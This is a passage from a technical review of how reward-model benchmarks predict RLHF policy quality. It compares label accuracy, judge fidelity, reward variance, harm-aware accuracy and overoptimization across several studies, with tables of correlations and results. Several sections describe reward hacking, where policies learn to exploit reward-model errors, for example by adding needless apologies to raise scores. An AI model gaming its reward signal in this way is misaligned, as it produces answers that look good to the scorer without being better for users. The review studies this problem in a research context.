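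| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for labels | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for labels and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for labels | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for labels and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | collapsed |

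Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the policies' results, compared with 0.947 for fidelity. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.22 for label accuracy, and 0.92 and 0.96 for fidelity. Training the 8B judge on labels alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2's pairs from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse than the one trained with the original judge.

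These correlations are based on only seven judges, and RRM-32B affects them heavily. Without it, the correlation for label accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and to about 0.65 on the other two benchmarks. Fidelity still correlates more strongly on all three, at 0.81 to 0.92, but six judges are too few to show that the difference is real. The case against label accuracy therefore comes mainly from one failed run. That run still matters, because a developer could not have predicted it by comparing the two judges' accuracy. Lineage could also have affected the results, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and the four new judges were built from Qwen3 models too.

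Fidelity also has weaknesses. A judge's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict, and a judge can be right for a reason that the reference explanation leaves out. Lai and colleagues found that Gemini's checks agreed well with people's, but they compared only 53 examples. Gemini also wrote the explanations used to train the two most successful judges, which may have raised their fidelity scores. The measure doesn't apply to scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

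The best policy's whole gain came from three chat benchmarks where language models judge the answers. It scored slightly lower than the untrained policy on the other five, which cover math, science, code and following precise instructions. Part of the improvement could therefore reflect a closer match to the judge models' preferences rather than better answers.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Ground truth | Reward models | Training algorithm | Result |
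|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 12,190 blind human votes | 9 | DPO on reward-selected pairs | correlation of 0.77 for PPE, negative for RewardBench |
| Ivison and colleagues | average of 11 benchmarks | 4 | PPO | RewardBench scores 19 points apart, policies 1.2 apart |
| Malik and colleagues | average of nine tasks at the best checkpoint | 17 | PPO | policies level off near 60 when matched, and do worse when mismatched |
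| Lai and colleagues | average of eight benchmarks | 7 judges | PPO | correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 for label accuracy, 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | a judge model's ratings | 6 | PPO | rank correlation of 0.37 |

PPE had the clearest success of any benchmark. Its study used human votes both to test the reward models and to judge the policies, and it was the only one of the five without online training. The PPO studies measured outcomes further from what the benchmarks test, so that difference, rather than PPO, may explain part of their weaker results. When Wen and colleagues used one gold model for both the benchmark and the outcome, accuracy was a useful guide to PPO results, at least among closely related reward models. None of these studies combined online reinforcement learning with votes from real users, which would be the most relevant test for someone building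 a chat assistant.

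## Why reward models with equal accuracy train different policies

Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy and found that a policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed. Ranking accuracy can't distinguish such cases because it only measures how many pairs a reward model orders correctly. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which pairs the model gets wrong, or how the model scores the unusual responses that a policy learns to write under strong optimization.

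### Reward variance

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three responses to a prompt. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, from best to worst. Another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both have perfect accuracy, and both pick the same response in best-of-n, but the first separates the responses far more clearly. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance,

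$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. The variance is 0.107 for the first reward model and 0.000067 for the second, a factor of 1,600. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because responses that the policy rarely writes barely count.

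Variance matters because PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are policy gradient methods. They change the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises its average score fastest. If all the likely responses score about the same, no direction raises the average much and the steps are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the average reward by an amount $\gamma$ is at least of the order

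$$t_\gamma = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. This holds for the true reward as well as for the reward used in training.

When variance falls by a factor of 1,600, the bound grows by a factor of about 12, but the actual slowdown can be larger. In the example, the gaps between scores in the second set are one-fortieth the size of those in the first. Without a drift penalty, a policy trained by plain gradient steps would go through the same changes with either reward model but take 40 times as long with the second.

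With a drift penalty, the two reward models also lead to different final policies. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best possible policy under the first reward model makes the best response about nine million times as likely as the worst. Under the second, the best response is only 1.5 times as likely as the worst.

Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrong can train a policy quickly if it scores one good response far above the rest. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, and it doesn't establish how common such cases are.

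### Testing variance on language models

Razin and colleagues built a reward model that was perfectly accurate but, on many prompts, gave different responses nearly equal scores. To do this, they multiplied the scores of ArmoRM, their gold model, by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. They compared the resulting model with the five reward models they had trained on different shares of the policy's own responses. They trained the policy with RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

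With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the flat reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. ArmoRM's variance was 0.26, while the five imperfect models ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different fine-tuning and with a different gold model. The table gives Pearson correlations between properties of the six reward models and the gains after one epoch.

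| Experiment | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | On-policy accuracy and true reward | Variance and accuracy averaged, and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

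(The accuracy in the last column combines on-policy and off-policy pairs.)

Variance predicts how fast the training reward rises, but outside the first experiment it predicts true quality much less well. The correlations for accuracy are low partly because one of the six reward models was designed to be accurate but to train policies slowly. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't argue that accuracy is harmful. When they trained for longer with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also gained more true quality for the same amount of drift from the initial policy.

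### How much normalization helps

Developers often rescale rewards, which removes some differences in variance. Standard GRPO takes each response's score, subtracts the average score for that prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so the two reward models in the example would train the policy identically.

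Razin and colleagues normalized less thoroughly. They calculated one average and one standard deviation for each reward model from 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, then used them for every prompt. This makes overall scales comparable, but a reward model that is flat on half the prompts stays flat on them. GRPO's division would restore ArmoRM's scores on those prompts almost exactly, so the flat model should lose most of its disadvantage. Razin and colleagues did not test this, and used GRPO only to compare public reward models across policies.

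Dividing by the standard deviation can make GRPO train the policy on noise. If three equally good responses get different scores only because of noise in the reward model, GRPO still stretches those scores to the same range as it would for real differences in quality. The division also can't help when the sampled responses all score the same. Suppose a reward model gives a high score only to a response that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts, and the same low score to every other response. About 99% of groups of eight samples will contain no high-scoring response, so GRPO will have no difference to enlarge.

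Normalization also preserves the relative spacing of the scores. A middle-ranked response can score close to the best one or close to the worst without affecting accuracy, and this too can determine what a policy learns.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shuning Shang and colleagues classify wrong rewards by their effect on training. They start from a rule for how policy gradient changes the probability of a response. Each response $y$ has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and in the simplest case the logit changes at the rate

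$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. A response therefore gains ground fastest if it scores well above average and the policy already writes it often.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to write the bad response, which is reward hacking |
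| A bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best one, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it for a long time |
| A response has the wrong score, but still scores below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is the best response: the policy writes it less often anyway |
| The policy almost never writes the wrongly scored response | Benign: it has little influence on the updates |
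| A mediocre response scores too low, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

The proof behind the fourth row requires the response's starting probability to be extremely small, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. An overrated response that is rare at the start can still take over during a long training run.

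### How a mediocre response stalls training

Shang and colleagues illustrate the surprising last row with five possible responses. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one version, the starting policy produces the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and the bad ones 45% in total, so its average reward is 0.

With accurate rewards, the best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre response's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the best response becomes less likely at first. The policy moves almost entirely to the mediocre response, and progress then nearly stops because little reward variance is left.

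If the reward model instead gives the mediocre response −1, the policy's average score drops to −0.9. The best response's logit now grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while the mediocre response's logit falls, so the policy moves directly toward the best response.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost to stalling grows without limit as the starting probability $p$ of the best response approaches zero. The time needed is at least of the order $p^{-14/13}$ with accurate rewards, and at most of the order $1/p$ with the mediocre response marked down. The ratio of these bounds doubles only when $p$ falls by a factor of about 8,000, though the real gap may be larger.

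Whether the error helps also depends on how long training lasts. At the start of the example, accurate rewards raise the true average at a rate of 0.23, while the altered rewards lower it at a rate of 0.01. A developer who stops early would do better to use the accurate reward model and accept a policy near 0.8.

The proof covers a single prompt and responses that have nothing in common. In a language model, making one response more likely also changes the probability of similar ones. The researchers show that a mediocre response does not necessarily block progress if it resembles the best one, but can block it permanently if the two are opposed.

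They also found stalling in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to satisfy two formatting rules at once. One reward gave half a point for each rule, and the other gave a point only when the response obeyed both. Both rewards rank a fully correct response above every other response, so they are equally accurate on any pair that contains one. When one rule was much easier at the start, the policy trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that rule. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both rules in only about half of the runs in that setting, and neither rule in the rest.

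### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this classification to modify ranking accuracy. A benchmark can't identify every harmless error, because it doesn't contain true rewards, but it can check whether a wrongly ranked response scores below the policy's average. For $N$ items with chosen responses $y_i^{+}$ and sets $R_i$ of rejected responses, harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{y\in R_i} r(x_i,y) \;<\; \max\big\{\,r(x_i,y_i^{+}),\;\bar r(x_i)\,\big\}\Big]$$

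Suppose a reward model scores a chosen response 1.2 and a rejected one 1.5, and the policy's own responses average 2.0. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because both responses score below the policy's average and training would push the policy away from both. If the rejected response scored 2.4, both measures would count an error.

The measure requires sampling from the policy. The researchers estimated the average from ten responses per prompt, which takes little compute compared with a training run. One weakness is that a reward model can improve its harm-aware accuracy by overrating the policy's own responses, because more of the rejected responses then fall below the average.

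Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four policies with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO and three runs per combination. ArmoRM again supplied the true rewards. The table shows Spearman correlations with the gain in true reward, calculated from the published results and rounded to one decimal place. The first two columns use pairs from the training prompts, and the last uses RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain. ArmoRM relabelled the pairs for all three columns.

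| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted the results better for the two Llama policies and about equally well for the others. For Qwen, the two measures ranked the 13 reward models in the same order, because the untrained policy's responses scored so low that almost no test response scored below their average. The correlations stayed below 0.4, and with 13 reward models even a correlation of 0.5 would not be statistically significant.

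For every policy, RewardBench 2 ranked the reward models less accurately than the training prompts did, and for OLMo it nearly reversed their order. Relabeling the benchmark with ArmoRM ruled out disagreement about which response is better, so the likely cause is that the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those in training.

### When another reward model defines the truth

These results depend on using ArmoRM as the gold model, which judges quality. When Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.2 1B experiment with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold model, the other five reward models from the same series took the top five places, up from the middle of the table with ArmoRM.

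Accuracy also became a good predictor, with a published Spearman correlation of about 0.8 for ordinary accuracy and 0.9 for harm-aware accuracy. The weak correlations in the main test therefore do not hold in general. Reward models closely related to the gold model will agree with it on test pairs and also train policies that it scores highly, which makes accuracy look useful. When the reward models differ from the gold model in less obvious ways, those differences show up less in accuracy. Nobody knows which case better resembles training for human preferences.

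The researchers also had GPT models compare the trained policies with the starting ones, and found similar trends.

### Behaviour under strong optimization

A reward model can have enough variance and make few harmful errors on the starting policy's responses, yet fail later in training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pattern, called overoptimization, in which true quality rises for a time, then often declines as reward hacking begins.

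Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the standard way to study overoptimization. They used a large gold reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The gold model could then score the policy at every stage. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the smaller model's score and the gold model's as the amount of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization throughout their experiments, although larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

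An accuracy score is one number for one fixed set of responses, and a few errors on that set can matter a great deal during policy training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Suppose two reward models each get 900 of 1,000 benchmark pairs right. One makes 100 unrelated mistakes. The other makes 90 unrelated mistakes and ten more because it prefers responses with a needless apology. Only the second gives the policy a simple way to raise its score on every prompt. After enough training, most responses may contain an apology, even though that error affected only 1% of the benchmark. Wen and colleagues likewise concluded that accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimization.

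### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that very accurate reward models can be worse than moderately accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. For all three qualities, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies.

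The evidence for a paradox is weak. The most accurate reward models reached 69% for relevance, 77% for factuality and 70% for completeness, so the experiment didn't test the accuracies of 90% or more that top models reach on RewardBench. The models that judged the trained policies scored 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, less than a percentage point better than the best reward models tested. Such judges could easily miss a real improvement or reward a mistake they share with the reward models.

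The most accurate reward model may also, by chance, not train the best policy. If ten reward models differed in accuracy but were equally useful for training, one of the nine less accurate ones would train the best policy 90% of the time. Convincing evidence would need to show that the most accurate model reliably trains worse policies than a less accurate one over repeated runs.

Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models avoid overfitting and give feedback better suited to the task. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the most successful one gave more variable rewards on the relevance and completeness tasks but less variable rewards on the factuality task. These differences don't suggest a single cause. They also don't directly test Razin and colleagues' theory, because the rewards were measured over the course of training. Chen and colleagues note that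 they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

Razin and colleagues offer a narrower explanation for results like these. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly. A less accurate reward model can therefore produce a better policy in a short training run if its rewards have higher variance, even if low accuracy is not an advantage in itself.

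### Designing a benchmark around overoptimization

In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs to find which best predict overoptimization, which accuracy on ordinary pairs can miss. Their results favour using several correct and several incorrect solutions per problem, from many models and without a systematic difference in style. These changes improve the test while keeping accuracy as the measure. But the evidence comes from math problems and best-of-n selection, so it doesn't establish that the same designs would predict overoptimization in long training runs on open-ended requests.

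### No single order suits every policy

Variance and harm-aware accuracy both depend on what the policy generates, so two policies can train best with different reward models. Razin and colleagues prove that for some pairs of reward models, each trains one group of starting policies quickly and another arbitrarily slowly. In their construction, each reward model gives a high score to one good response and the same low score to everything else, and each group of policies almost never generates one of the two good responses.

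They also trained six policies with four public reward models. The table shows each reward model's RewardBench score in the first row, followed by the gain in true reward under RLOO, again as scored by ArmoRM.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
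| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Three different reward models each ranked first for at least one policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, so a developer who chose by variance alone would have picked it every time. Training with it produced the largest increase in the score it assigned, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and little of the gain was real.

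The training algorithm also matters. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the Pythia 1B policy 84% of the best available gain with RLOO but only 51% with GRPO, where it came last. For best-of-n, where score gaps don't matter, Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Shang and colleagues found an even sharper reversal. Of their 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward produced the largest gain for OLMo and the worst result for each of the other three policies, two of which became much worse than before training. In comparisons judged by a GPT model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct trained with this reward model won under 1% of the time against its starting version. Any fixed ranking of these reward models must therefore be wrong for at least one of the four policies. The lineage effect that Malik and colleagues reported is another reason a single ranking can't suit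 every policy.

Razin and colleagues' results support the argument that a default ranking still screens out poor reward models. Across their six policies, always using the reward model with the highest RewardBench score would have lost an average of 5% of the best available gain, compared with 12% for choosing at random and 22% for always using the lowest scorer.

Anyone checking the leaderboard would also have been warned of the two collapses. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward scores 39.0 on RewardBench 2, the second-lowest score among the 11 reward models in Shang and colleagues' test that have an official one. Its accuracy on the training prompts ranked sixth of 13, which gave no such warning.

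Screening by benchmark score can also rule out useful reward models. RM-Gemma-2B has the lowest RewardBench 2 score of the 11 reward models, at 30.6, yet it produced the second-largest gains for both OLMo and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The highest scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked second to last for both.
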